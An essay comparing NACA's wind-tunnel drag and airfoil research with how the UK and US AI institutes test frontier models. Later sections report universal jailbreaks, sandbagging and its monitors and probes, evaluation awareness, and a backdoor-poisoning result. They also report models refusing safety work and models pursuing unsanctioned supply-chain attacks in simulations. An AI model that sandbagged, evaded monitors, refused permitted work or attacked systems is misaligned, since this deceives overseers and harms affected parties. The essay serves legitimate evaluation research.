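In April 1938 the US Navy asked Langley why its new fighter, the Brewster Buffalo, was so slow, and wanted an answer within a week. The air stream in Langley's Full-Scale Tunnel measured 30 by 60 feet, so engineers could test the aircraft itself instead of a model. They found that the landing gear, exhaust stacks, gunsight and gun installation stuck out and caused far more drag than Brewster had allowed for.

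Two histories give different figures for how much speed the Buffalo could gain from modification. *Engineer in Charge*, a history of Langley (NASA 2023), puts its speed in flight at 250 miles an hour before modification and 281 after. *Cave of the Winds*, NASA's history of the tunnel, gives 277 as the prototype's speed in flight. It gives Langley's calculated speed, based on tunnel measurements, as 248, or 291 with every change the engineers tried. The 250 in *Engineer in Charge* is probably the calculated 248, rounded. A modified Buffalo later reached 304 miles an hour, enough to meet the navy's requirement of 300.

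At a given engine power, speed rises only with the cube root of the reduction in drag. To go from 248 to 291 miles an hour, the Buffalo had to lose nearly 40 per cent of its drag, and no single part accounted for anywhere near that much.

The army and navy were soon sending Langley their other prototypes, and the engineers settled on a procedure. They first fixed tufts of wool to the aircraft as delivered to see where the air flow was disturbed. Then they made the aircraft as smooth as they could by removing the antenna and other projections, taping over gaps, filling awkward corners with putty, and sometimes fitting a pointed wooden nose to a blunt-nosed aircraft. The aircraft could not have flown in this state, but measuring it gave them a minimum drag for comparison. Finally, they restored the aircraft to service condition one part at a time, measuring the drag after each change.

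*Review of Drag Cleanup Tests in Langley Full-Scale Tunnel* (Coe 1976) gives the results for the Seversky XP-41, which Langley tested in 18 conditions. The cowling and the cooling air flowing through it added 18.6 per cent to the drag of the sealed aircraft. The oil cooler added 10.2 per cent, gaps around the cowling flaps 5.4, the antenna 4.8, and a sanded walkway 4.2. Removing the canopy fairing, which the engineers had added as an improvement, reduced the drag by 1.2 per cent.

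The XP-41 as delivered had about 66 per cent more drag than the sealed version. Langley worked out practical changes that would cut the excess to about 30 per cent and make the aircraft roughly 8 per cent faster.

### From 23 aircraft to rules for designers

Seversky could use those figures to improve the XP-41, but other companies were building different aircraft. Langley got more general results by comparing the same part on several aircraft. These are some of its measurements for oil coolers. For scale, the total drag coefficient of the sealed XP-41 was about 0.017.

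| Aircraft | How the oil cooler was installed | Added drag coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Grumman XF4F-2 | In the wing, with air leaving through the upper surface at about 45° | 0.0020 |
| Seversky XP-41 | Sharp-edged scoop under the fuselage, with air leaving at about 60° | 0.0017 |
| Douglas A-20A | Original installation | 0.0018 |
| Douglas A-20A | Flush inlet and a gradually widening duct | 0.0008 |
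| Grumman XF4F-3 | Ducts under the wings | 0.0008 |
| Grumman XF4F-3 | The same, after further streamlining | 0.0001 |

An oil cooler therefore need not slow an aircraft much. Langley also explained the differences. If one ignores the heat the air picks up, the power lost in a cooling duct is P = QΔp, where Q is the volume of air passing through each second and Δp is its pressure loss. A designer can reduce the power lost by letting in less air or making its passage easier. On the Bell XP-39, Langley cut the height of the wing duct's outlet from 6 to 3 per cent of the chord. The radiator still had enough air at high speed, and the cooling drag coefficient fell from 0.0023 to 0.0008.

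Coe repeats seven such rules for ducts. For example, designers should avoid bends, and a duct that widens in all directions should do so at an angle of no more than 7°. Designers should also control the flow by changing the size of the outlet, and avoid shutters inside the duct.

Some rules applied only under certain conditions. A row of protruding rivets a fifth of the way back along a wing can make smooth airflow turbulent and add a lot of drag. The same rivets add much less drag if the air has already become turbulent farther forward. A designer who knew the reason could apply the rule to a wing that Langley had never tested.

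By the end of 1944, Langley had run 35 such drag tests in the tunnel, 25 of them using the full clean-up procedure. Its engineers pooled the results for 23 aircraft in two summary reports. They also taught engine cooling in the loft of a model shop to company engineers, who then taught their colleagues. A NASA fact sheet (1995) calls drag clean-up the most important work NACA did during the war, though Roland's warning about NACA's admirers also applies to NASA, its successor.

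During the war, the whole industry shared the engineering knowledge produced by the clean-up programme, but outsiders mostly could not read it because NACA restricted the summaries to selected readers. By the 1970s the summaries were hard to find. Coe republished them for designers of light aircraft in 1976, leaving out guns and other items of no civilian use.

### How the institutes get access to models

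CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* dates the first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Specialists from other parts of government may join the tests. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover models before and after release. They are meant to keep the government informed about AI capabilities and foreign competition, and to encourage companies to improve their products voluntarily.

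UK AISI also relies on developers' cooperation. It usually reaches a model through an API, which lets its software send requests to the developer's computers. The version it tests may not yet be public, or may have different safeguards from the public one. UK AISI often can't even fine-tune the model, whereas Langley's engineers could take the cowling off an aircraft and look inside.

A model can also change after the test. UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release and later received a newer version under the same name. That version completed both of the institute's large simulated cyberattacks, one of which no model had completed before.

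At first the two institutes published some of their joint work, issuing reports in November and December 2024 on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before release. UK AISI acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that until the end of 2025 it shared its results mainly with government and AI companies, but it has continued to publish some results for named models. In September 2026, for example, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations, and did so more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

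### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The institute's first broad account of its tests came out in December 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines two years of results from more than 30 systems. The main trends are steep:

| Type of task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% solved, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
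| Hacking tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% solved, late 2023 | About 50%, 2025 |
| Simplified steps towards self-replication, such as buying computing time | Under 5% solved, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions | About 40% below human experts, 2022 | Up to 60% above them, 2025 |

The last row compares models with people who had doctorates or similar experience. UK AISI wrote more than 280 questions each in biology and chemistry, on topics such as designing an experiment or interpreting the output of a computer program. The experts scored 38 per cent in biology, so a model whose score was 60 per cent higher than theirs scored about 61 per cent.

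The institute also used tests closer to practical work. It asked models to write laboratory protocols, had other models mark them on a ten-point scale, and tried out selected protocols in a laboratory. In a separate study, people without scientific training wrote protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with access to a frontier model as for those with only the internet, though the margin of error is wide, from 2.8 to 7.9.

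To test safeguards, specialists acted as attackers and looked for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. They found one for every system they tested. Breaking one model's safeguards against biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert effort, while breaking those of another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours.

The figures for hacking soon went out of date. UK AISI tracks progress by estimating a model's time horizon, which is the time an expert would need for tasks that the model completes with a given reliability. Under its test conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In late 2025 the institute estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How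 fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). The revision raises the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and the test was becoming too easy. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. UK AISI had also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that the institute couldn't calculate a horizon. It is now building harder tests, some with active defences.

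Ministers can learn a lot from these trends, but they are less useful to developers because UK AISI doesn't name the models, withholds its methods for the most dangerous tasks, and rarely explains why one model did better than another. It intended the report to show broad trends, and it advises readers not to use it to compare companies.

One result comes closer to design advice. Staff spent two weeks improving the software around a hacking agent, including its prompts and its tool for issuing commands, while keeping the same underlying model. The agent's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The best version needed about 13 per cent as many tokens as an unimproved one to reach a 25 per cent success rate. This suggests to developers that the surrounding software is worth improving, but it doesn't show which improvement to copy, because the published comparison covers all of them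 together.

### CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek

CAISI's most detailed published product tests are of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models. CAISI first evaluated several of them together, then tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the most capable American models, while DeepSeek's own results had suggested about two months.

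CAISI committed in advance to nine benchmarks covering hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI itself ran DeepSeek's model on cloud processors, and it checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions.

CAISI's overall ranking uses a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models, then converted the abilities to a scale on which each extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of tasks at a difficulty where DeepSeek's model solves half.

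This method treats ability as a single quantity, but the results for DeepSeek's V4 Pro were very uneven. The model scored 96 or 97 per cent on three mathematics contests, against 96 to 100 for GPT-5.5. It scored 44 per cent against 78 on PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, and 46 against 79 on a set of abstract puzzles. The hacking scores were 32 and 71, though CAISI estimated DeepSeek's figure from only part of the test. A different mix of subjects would have given a different lag. UK AISI, judging by hacking alone, placed a group of open-weight models that included V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed ones. It had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

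The abstract puzzles and PortBench were not public, so DeepSeek could not easily have trained on them. V4 Pro's low scores on them might mean that DeepSeek had tuned it to well-known benchmarks, or that it is worse at these kinds of work. CAISI did not establish which. CAISI's figures are more useful to a buyer, who can also see from them that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks.

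The public has seen only a few of the more than 40 evaluations that CAISI had completed by May 2026. Besides the joint tests of 2024 and the DeepSeek evaluations, CAISI published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November 2025. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI released a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3. Even before it was ordered to stop publishing its assessments of American models, CAISI had published much more about Chinese models than about the models American companies had lent it.

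### Should anyone judge the institutes as design laboratories?

There is a good case that the institutes are inspectors and advisers on national security, and that comparing them with NACA misjudges them. Before a new model is widely available, ministers need to know whether it could help someone attack a power station. A trend line or a confidential warning is enough for that purpose. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists policy decisions and work with developers among the report's uses. UK AISI passes its findings on hacking to officials and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses, and none of these readers needs to know how to build a better model.

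The institutes also depend on companies' goodwill. A developer that lends an unreleased model may refuse next time if the tester explains the model's weaknesses to rivals. NACA faced the same problem. In 1943 an average of 45 industry representatives were at Langley each day, up from fewer than three in the mid-1930s, and some used their visits to spy on competitors.

Inspection also takes time from research. Langley's managers complained before the war that requests to test specific aircraft were displacing long-term work. An AI institute that tried to inspect every important model and also study model design in general might do both badly.

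These are sound reasons not to call the institutes failures for lacking a catalogue like NACA's, but they don't show that inspection can't produce one. The navy wanted a quick answer about the Buffalo rather than a theory of drag, and Langley worked for competing manufacturers and marked its charts confidential. Langley still produced rules for all designers because its engineers traced the drag to particular parts, used the same procedure on many aircraft, and compared the results.

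The institutes could do something similar with safeguards, which developers can often switch on and off separately. UK AISI attributes recent improvements to better safety training, extra software that monitors conversations, and faster discovery and repair of jailbreaks, but it has not published how much each contributed. CAISI already receives models with their safeguards removed, so testers could start with one of these and restore one layer at a time, recording how many hours an expert needs to get past the safeguards at each stage. The order would matter, as it sometimes did at Langley, because a monitor may add little to a model that already refuses most requests. If the institutes had results from several companies, they could publish how many hours each kind of protection added without naming them or describing an attack.

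UK AISI has already drawn one useful general lesson from pooled results, though it is much less specific than a rule about the angle of a duct. It compared models' scores on a standard science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The scores accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. Developers therefore shouldn't expect a more capable model to be harder to misuse. UK AISI concluded that protection depends mostly on how much effort developers put into it.

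In July 2026 the institute published early lessons from attacking the monitors that AI companies use internally. In October it set out the technical practices it thought developers most urgently needed. That year it also investigated why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, an incident UK AISI had disclosed earlier, and looked for wider lessons about oversight.

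Testers can restore parts one by one to study the effects of what developers add around a model, such as monitors, tools and instructions. This approach can't identify which training data or method gave the model an ability, because nobody can remove those from a finished model. For that, testers need controlled studies, or training records that only the developer holds.

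## Checks of laboratory results against real use

Two wind tunnels could give the same result for a model wing, and that result could still be wrong for the aircraft. NACA could check by testing full-size wings and by flying. The AI institutes would have to compare their test results with how AI models behave in real use, and they have done much less of this than NACA did.

### Why small models misled designers

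The difference between what a small model does in a wind tunnel and what the full-size aircraft does in flight is known as scale effect. It comes from the viscosity, or stickiness, of air, which affects a small, slow body more than a large, fast one. The Reynolds number expresses the balance:

R = ρVl/μ

Here ρ is the density of the air, V the speed, l a length such as the wing's chord, and μ the viscosity. Well below the speed of sound, air flows in much the same pattern round two bodies of the same shape if their Reynolds numbers are equal, so the lift and drag coefficients measured on one apply to the other.

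A wing with a chord of 5 feet, flying at 100 miles an hour near sea level, has a Reynolds number of about 4.7 million. A one-twentieth-scale model has a chord of 3 inches and, at the same speed, a Reynolds number of about 234,000. Matching the full-size wing by speed alone would require air moving at 2,000 miles an hour, far above the speed of sound, where air behaves differently. In 1921 Max Munk, then a technical assistant at NACA, proposed compressing the air instead. At 20 atmospheres, air is about 20 times as dense but hardly more viscous, so the model has about the same Reynolds number as the full-size wing at the same speed.

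*Engineer in Charge* (Hansen, 1987) reports that earlier tunnels usually reached about a tenth of the Reynolds number of flight. At such low values, the air broke away early from thick wings, so thin, highly arched ones looked best. Nearly all the aircraft of the First World War had very thin wings, which needed many struts and wires to stay rigid. Those built by Junkers and Fokker were the main exceptions. More tests in other small tunnels would not have exposed the mistake, because those tunnels had the same low Reynolds number.

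Munk's variable-density tunnel began work at Langley in October 1922. Its staff could test one model at two pressures and see the scale effect directly. Jacobs, in *Characteristics of Propeller Sections Tested in the Variable Density Wind Tunnel*, did this with six sections that differed only in thickness. The Reynolds number was about 170,000 at 1 atmosphere and 3.5 million at 20. These are the maximum lift coefficients for four of the sections:

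| Thickness, per cent of chord | At 1 atmosphere | At 20 atmospheres |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.929 | 0.933 |
| 10 | 1.237 | 1.438 |
| 12 | 1.336 | 1.492 |
| 20 | 1.462 | 1.181 |

The thickest section had 9 per cent more lift than the 12 per cent section at low pressure but 21 per cent less at high pressure. No single correction factor could have converted the low-pressure results into the high-pressure ones, because the change was small for one section, large for two and in the opposite direction for the fourth. Except on the thickest section, Jacobs found little scale effect on the angle at which lift was zero or on how fast lift rose as the wing tilted. Designers could therefore trust small models for some quantities but not for maximum lift, which determines landing speed.

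### Full-size wings and flight tests

Compressed air gave the variable-density tunnel the right Reynolds number, but the air was also unusually turbulent. Langley learned how much this mattered after it finished the Full-Scale Tunnel in 1931, at a cost of just over a million dollars. Tests of large wings there showed drag rising with thickness much more slowly than results from the variable-density tunnel had suggested. The error mattered to designers, who had to weigh the extra drag of a thicker inner wing against its advantages.

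Results from the Full-Scale Tunnel kept agreeing with flight measurements, and some of its staff began to say that figures from the older, smaller tunnel had little to do with flying. The older tunnel's defenders admitted its faults but pointed out that full-size wings were too cumbersome and expensive for testing dozens of related shapes. Both sides had a point, and the laboratory kept using the small tunnel to compare shapes and the large one to check the results.

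Eastman Jacobs, who ran the variable-density tunnel, also introduced a correction for turbulence, which makes the flow over a model resemble the flow at a higher Reynolds number in smooth air. He multiplied the Reynolds number of each test by a turbulence factor. This tunnel's factor was 2.6, the highest at Langley, so a test at a Reynolds number of 3 million counted as one at 7.8 million. Langley's other tunnels adopted the method, although Hansen describes the evidence behind it as slender.

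One weakness of the correction, according to Goett and Bullivant's *Tests of N.A.C.A. 0009, 0012, and 0018 Airfoils*, was that Langley had derived it from conventional wings of medium thickness without allowing for the possibility that turbulence affected thick and thin wings differently. To supply better data, Goett and Bullivant tested three wings, 9, 12 and 18 per cent thick and each 6 feet by 36 feet, in the Full-Scale Tunnel, which had a turbulence factor of only 1.1. They still had to subtract the effect of the supports on the air flow, which came to 13 per cent of the thickest wing's drag.

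Goett and Bullivant left their maximum-lift figures uncorrected for turbulence because earlier measurements in the tunnel agreed well with those on aircraft in flight. They had no such assurance about drag. NACA was planning to resolve the drag question by measuring how much momentum the air lost in passing over a wing. A rack of small tubes behind the wing can measure this loss both in flight and in a tunnel, whereas a balance cannot be used to measure the drag of a wing in flight.

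### The laminar-flow wing in service

NACA's low-drag airfoils did well in laboratory tests but lost much of their advantage in service. Their thickest part was farther back than on a conventional wing, and the air pressure fell steadily over the front, which helped keep the flow laminar, or smooth. In a new low-turbulence tunnel, the first such model had about half the drag of a conventional wing. In its annual report for 1939, NACA announced a reduction of about two-thirds in a wing's basic air resistance.

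The North American P-51 Mustang was the first aircraft to use one of NACA's laminar-flow wing sections. The section made it faster and gave it a longer range, but the improvement was smaller than wind-tunnel tests had indicated. Hansen attributes the shortfall to factories that could not build wings accurately enough and crews who could not keep them clean. Such flaws increased drag by a larger percentage on wings that had less drag to begin with. In ordinary flying, the flow stayed laminar only in a very small region near the wing's front edge, although a NACA publicist wrote that it stayed laminar to about halfway along the chord.

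The tunnel measurements of the polished model were correct. By then Langley knew how to match the Reynolds number and had largely removed the turbulence, so checking either again would have found nothing wrong. But the factory-built wing was rougher than the model. Makers learned to build smoother wings, and the Mustang's was excellent at high speed anyway, but a designer who used the laboratory's drag figure without adjustment would have overestimated the aircraft's performance.

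### What AI benchmarks measure

Drag is the same quantity in a wind tunnel and in flight, but an AI benchmark usually measures one thing, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly, as evidence of another, such as its ability to reason. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The team had 29 expert reviewers and included a contributor from UK AISI. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Of the papers, 53.4 per cent offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, 31.2 per cent compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and only 16 per cent used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

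One example is a mathematics contest that bans calculators, so its organisers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model could do well on these questions and still make mistakes with the larger numbers in an engineer's calculation, so its score would not predict its performance at work. The early wind tunnels had a similar fault, because they took sound measurements under conditions that favoured the wrong result.

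The review is better evidence about academic benchmarks than about the institutes' own tests. It covers papers published up to 2024, and agreement between two reviewers reading the same paper was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, took a more direct approach and ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two benchmarks that both measure bias, for example, should rank the models more similarly than a bias benchmark and a reasoning benchmark would. After dropping eight benchmarks that separated the models poorly or had formatting problems, they found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models quite differently. Benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge ranked them so similarly that the two labels may describe a single ability.

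BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model, but its accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias tests. In one question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. A developer could therefore raise the score by improving the model's reasoning without reducing its bias.

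Sharing a format, such as multiple choice or essays graded by another model, predicted how similar two benchmarks' rankings were about twice as strongly as sharing a subject did. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement among safety tests does not necessarily mean the tests are bad, since "safety" covers many different things. But a buyer who sees that a model scored high for refusing harmful requests on one benchmark cannot assume it would do well on another.

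### Elicitation and evaluation awareness

A capability test can also fail to predict real use because the testers did not get the model's best performance. UK AISI's two weeks of work on its hacking agent had already shown that the software around a model matters. AISI found a larger effect on SWE-bench, a public set of programming problems. In late 2024, the best software that outsiders had built around a model raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent over the best model with only basic tools. Even the strongest new models, with only basic tools, did not match the best agents built on the previous generation.

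An institute that tests a new model in a basic set-up may therefore report less ability than the public already gets from an older model. The gap had narrowed by late 2025, though AISI could not tell whether surrounding software had become less important or the benchmark had become too easy. AISI accepts that its tests may generally understate what models can do. Langley could use a number, 2.6, to adjust its results. The institutes have measured gains from better elicitation in particular cases, but these vary too much between tasks and models to serve as a general correction.

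A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, an ability evaluators call evaluation awareness. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* describes tests of whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. The institute found no confirmed sabotage, although two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to do safety-related work. Without prompting, the Opus preview showed fewer signs than Sonnet of suspecting a test, but both models could tell tests from real use when prompted. The lack of any mention of testing is therefore poor evidence that a model would behave the same way in real use.

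The greatest worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, hiding a dangerous ability. AISI confirmed that models, including open-weight models several generations old, can do this subtly when told to. As of December 2025, it had not detected any model sandbagging unprompted during its tests.

The institute tried to detect sandbagging with a monitor that read the model's answers and written reasoning, and with a probe, a small program trained to recognise signs of deception in the model's internal activity. With small models, the probe worked on both easy and hard tasks, while the monitor became less accurate as tasks got harder. With a larger model on a more complex task, both became less accurate, probably in part because they confused sandbagging with honest mistakes, which are more common on hard tasks. The institute caught no spontaneous sandbagging, but this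 result is therefore less reassuring for hard tests than for easy ones.

### Comparing test scores with results in practice

UK AISI's nearest equivalent to a flight test is its laboratory work in biology. Staff carried out selected AI-written protocols to check the ten-point scale used to grade them. A score below 5 meant that the protocol lacked some essential component. Staff confirmed that some of the protocols were feasible, but AISI gives no figure for how often a protocol with a good score led to a successful experiment.

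It also gave novices access to a language model while they attempted difficult laboratory tasks. Some succeeded, and those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. This suggests that a model's high score on written troubleshooting questions has some bearing on what people can do in a laboratory with its help. However, more determined novices may have asked more questions and also been more likely to succeed without help, which weakens the evidence that consulting the model made the difference.

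Results of hacking tests can change as conditions become more realistic. The models that could do about half of the apprentice-level tasks struggled in a simulated computer network, where an attack took nine stages. Of the first three stages, they increasingly managed the easiest but seldom the other two. Anyone judging from the short tasks alone would have overestimated how close the models were to carrying out a whole attack. Claude Mythos Preview soon closed this gap between doing short tasks and carrying out a whole attack.

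These tests were not run on real networks or against real defenders. AISI also warns that success on its simplified tests of self-replication doesn't guarantee success outside them. Models that passed were good at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access.

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI appears to have published a study comparing a model's pre-release test scores with the harm or benefit that followed. CAISI staff list this problem among the open questions in their field. Keller and colleagues ask how well such tests predict a system's later usefulness, risks and effects, and which test designs would be more informative.

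### NIST AI 800-4 and monitoring after release

Answering that question requires records of what models do in use. CAISI held three workshops on the subject in 2025, which drew about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. It published the findings in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, divide monitoring into six kinds, each with its own difficulties:

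| Kind of monitoring | What it checks | One difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Often nobody has a reliable set of correct answers |
| Operations | Whether the service is consistent | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people use and understand the system | Mostly unhappy users answer surveys |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | A model may behave better when it detects monitoring |
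| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Many organisations don't look for breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Effects on society | A harm may be spread too thinly to notice in any one case |

The hardest part of checking a model's test score against real use is probably that the correct answers are missing. A pilot could find an aircraft's true speed by timing it over a measured course, but a firm that uses a model to summarise contracts doesn't know which summaries are wrong unless somebody reads the contracts, which is the work it was trying to avoid. The firm may also need to keep checking for months, because a model's performance can change as its users bring it new kinds of work.

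The people who could make the comparison often lack half the data. A developer knows how its model scored but may not know how a customer's product uses it. The customer knows, but may have promised its own users not to share their records. Rao and colleagues also found that companies have little incentive to report failures. Public databases of AI incidents exist, but each has its own criteria, and workshop participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Counts from these databases can't give a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported or how many uses went well.

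Some developers have tools that summarise conversations without exposing individual users. Anthropic's tool, Clio, can show what people ask a model for, but not why they asked or what they did with the answer.

NIST AI 800-4 surveys problems but doesn't contain the methods that the practitioners CAISI consulted had repeatedly asked for. That makes it less useful than Jacobs's correction, which was crude but simple enough for any engineer to apply. Still, the workshops took place less than two years after the first AI institutes opened, while Langley took about nine years to get from a compressed-air tunnel to a full-size one that could check its results.

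### Do AI systems have stable regularities?

The deepest objection to comparing the institutes with NACA is that AI may offer nothing as durable to discover as the laws of airflow. Those laws were the same in 1945 as in 1922, so engineers could use the Reynolds number to relate a 3-inch model to a 5-foot wing, and later models to later wings. No formula predicts from a benchmark score what an AI model will do in a hospital. Developers also replace their models every few months, usually without disclosing what they changed. If a measurement describes only the model tested, the institutes could work for decades and produce only obsolete scores.

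Experts who deal with AI in use have a similar worry. One of the papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed warns that a standard written today is unlikely to be sufficient in a year. Vincenti cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that systematic engineering knowledge would also "lose all interest" if the thing it described stopped being useful. Aircraft remained useful, so NACA did not face this problem.

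One reply is that AI has its own regularities, which appear when researchers compare models of different sizes, but the evidence for this is uneven. The UK AI Security Institute's best-known trend tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete. The institute had to revise it within months, and newer models soon outpaced it. Trends in ability over time mostly reflect how much developers spent and what they invented, and neither need continue at the same rate.

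Controlled experiments support the reply better. In the poisoning study, the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor hardly changed with the size of the model or the amount of clean text. Like a drag curve, that result relates an outcome to factors a developer controls, but nobody has a theory that explains how far it should extend. Aerodynamicists knew in advance that tests at the same Reynolds number should agree, so they could look for a fault when the results differed.

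Another reply is that methods stay useful longer than the data they produce. This was certainly true in aeronautics. Hansen judges many of the curves in NACA's 1920 digest of wing data to be totally unreasonable, but the laboratory kept the practice of testing related shapes under fixed conditions and got better results once it had a better tunnel. Vincenti's group adapted Gray's technique for finding turbulent flow to speeds Gray had never tried. In AI, evaluators can use Inspect to test models that did not exist when UK AISI wrote the program. Desai and colleagues also repeated their analysis separately on 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released after it, and reached similar conclusions. The faults they found are largely in the benchmarks and remain when the models change.

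However, AI methods can become obsolete too. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning becomes less useful once models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A test that worked on a model that did not detect it was being tested may fail on a successor that does. The liquid film used on wings did not lose its usefulness in this way. The reply therefore holds for software, statistics and experimental design, but is weaker for methods that depend on how current models behave.

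Defenders of the comparison can also point out that aircraft changed quickly. NACA published its four-digit wing family in 1933, introduced the five-digit one in 1934 and had its first laminar-flow sections by 1939. In 1935 Theodore Theodorsen, Langley's leading theorist, opposed building another variable-density tunnel, arguing that such tunnels had "outlived themselves" and that there was little more need to test airfoils. The low-drag laminar-flow sections soon proved him wrong about the need for testing. Rapid change in aircraft did not prevent NACA from building up useful knowledge.

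That history addresses the complaint about speed but not the one about secrecy. Measurements of an old wing helped engineers predict how a new one would perform because they knew how the two shapes differed. Outsiders seldom know how two commercial models differ, so scores for those models do go out of date, much as critics claim. Measurements of models with published training data and methods are more likely to stay useful, because later researchers can see what has changed.

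The poisoning result implies that a few hundred documents might be enough to plant a backdoor even in a model the size of Llama-3.1 405B. Training a model that big on a proportionate amount of text would take nearly 1,000 times as much computing as the largest model in the study, so an institute is unlikely to train one just to test this. A company that was already training one could check by planting a harmless trigger in the training text and testing the model for it afterwards.

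## Records of who used the results

If a company planted a harmless trigger to check the poisoning result and published its findings, it would leave a clear record of using an institute's research. Most use is harder to trace. An engineer might read a report, change the design of a duct slightly and never write down why. A surviving record can show that a result reached a designer and changed a product, but not that the designer would have gone wrong without it, since another laboratory might have found the same thing a year later.

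### The low-drag engine cowling

Many aircraft of the 1920s had radial engines, whose cylinders stand in a ring like the spokes of a wheel. Designers left the cylinders exposed to the air to cool them, which caused a lot of drag. The US Navy accepted the drag because liquid-cooled engines leaked and their radiators cracked in hard landings on aircraft carriers.

In May 1926, at NACA's first conference for manufacturers, someone asked how far a metal cover, or cowling, could extend over an engine's cylinders without spoiling the cooling. Hansen, in *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling*, could not establish who asked. The most likely candidates are Charles Lawrance, who made air-cooled engines, and Captain Holden Richardson, who designed flying boats for the navy. According to Roland, the navy sent the first formal request a week later, about one of its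 fighters.

That morning the visitors had watched a demonstration of Langley's new propeller research tunnel, the largest wind tunnel in the world. Its air stream was 20 feet across, so engineers could test a real engine with its propeller and fuselage. The two surplus submarine engines meant to drive the tunnel did not work properly yet, so the staff ran it on compressed air for about a minute.

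Fred Weick, who ran the tunnel, planned tests of ten arrangements, from a bare engine to a completely enclosed one, and sent the plan to the military air services and interested manufacturers for approval. The tests used parameter variation, but before measuring the drag of each cowling, Weick's team altered the cowling until the engine ran about as cool as it did in the open. Otherwise, the cowling with the least drag could have ruined the engine by overheating it.

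The complete cowling, No. 10, overheated at first. The team reshaped the opening at the nose and the exit slot behind the cylinders, and added baffles that steered air over the hottest parts. No. 10 then reduced drag 2.6 times as much as the best conventional cowling did.

NACA published the cowling result in November 1928. On a Curtiss Hawk borrowed from the army, the cowling raised the top speed from 118 to 137 miles an hour, which implies about 36 per cent less drag for the whole aircraft at the same engine power. In February 1929 a Lockheed Air Express flew from Los Angeles to New York in a record 18 hours and 13 minutes, with a cowling that had raised its top speed from 157 to 177 miles an hour. Lockheed telegraphed NACA that the record would have been impossible without the cowling. The cowling won NACA the Collier Trophy, the main American prize for aviation, and almost all manufacturers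 worldwide adopted it in the 1930s.

### How much of the credit was NACA's

Hansen considers the cowling a real achievement but says NACA's publicists claimed more credit for its adoption than the agency deserved. Crude cowlings already existed. NACA's contribution was more a procedure than an invention, because manufacturers had to fit the cowling to each aircraft, and its performance depended on the shape of the fuselage behind it. Hansen thinks it would have helped a Bellanca or a Stinson much less than it helped the Hawk.

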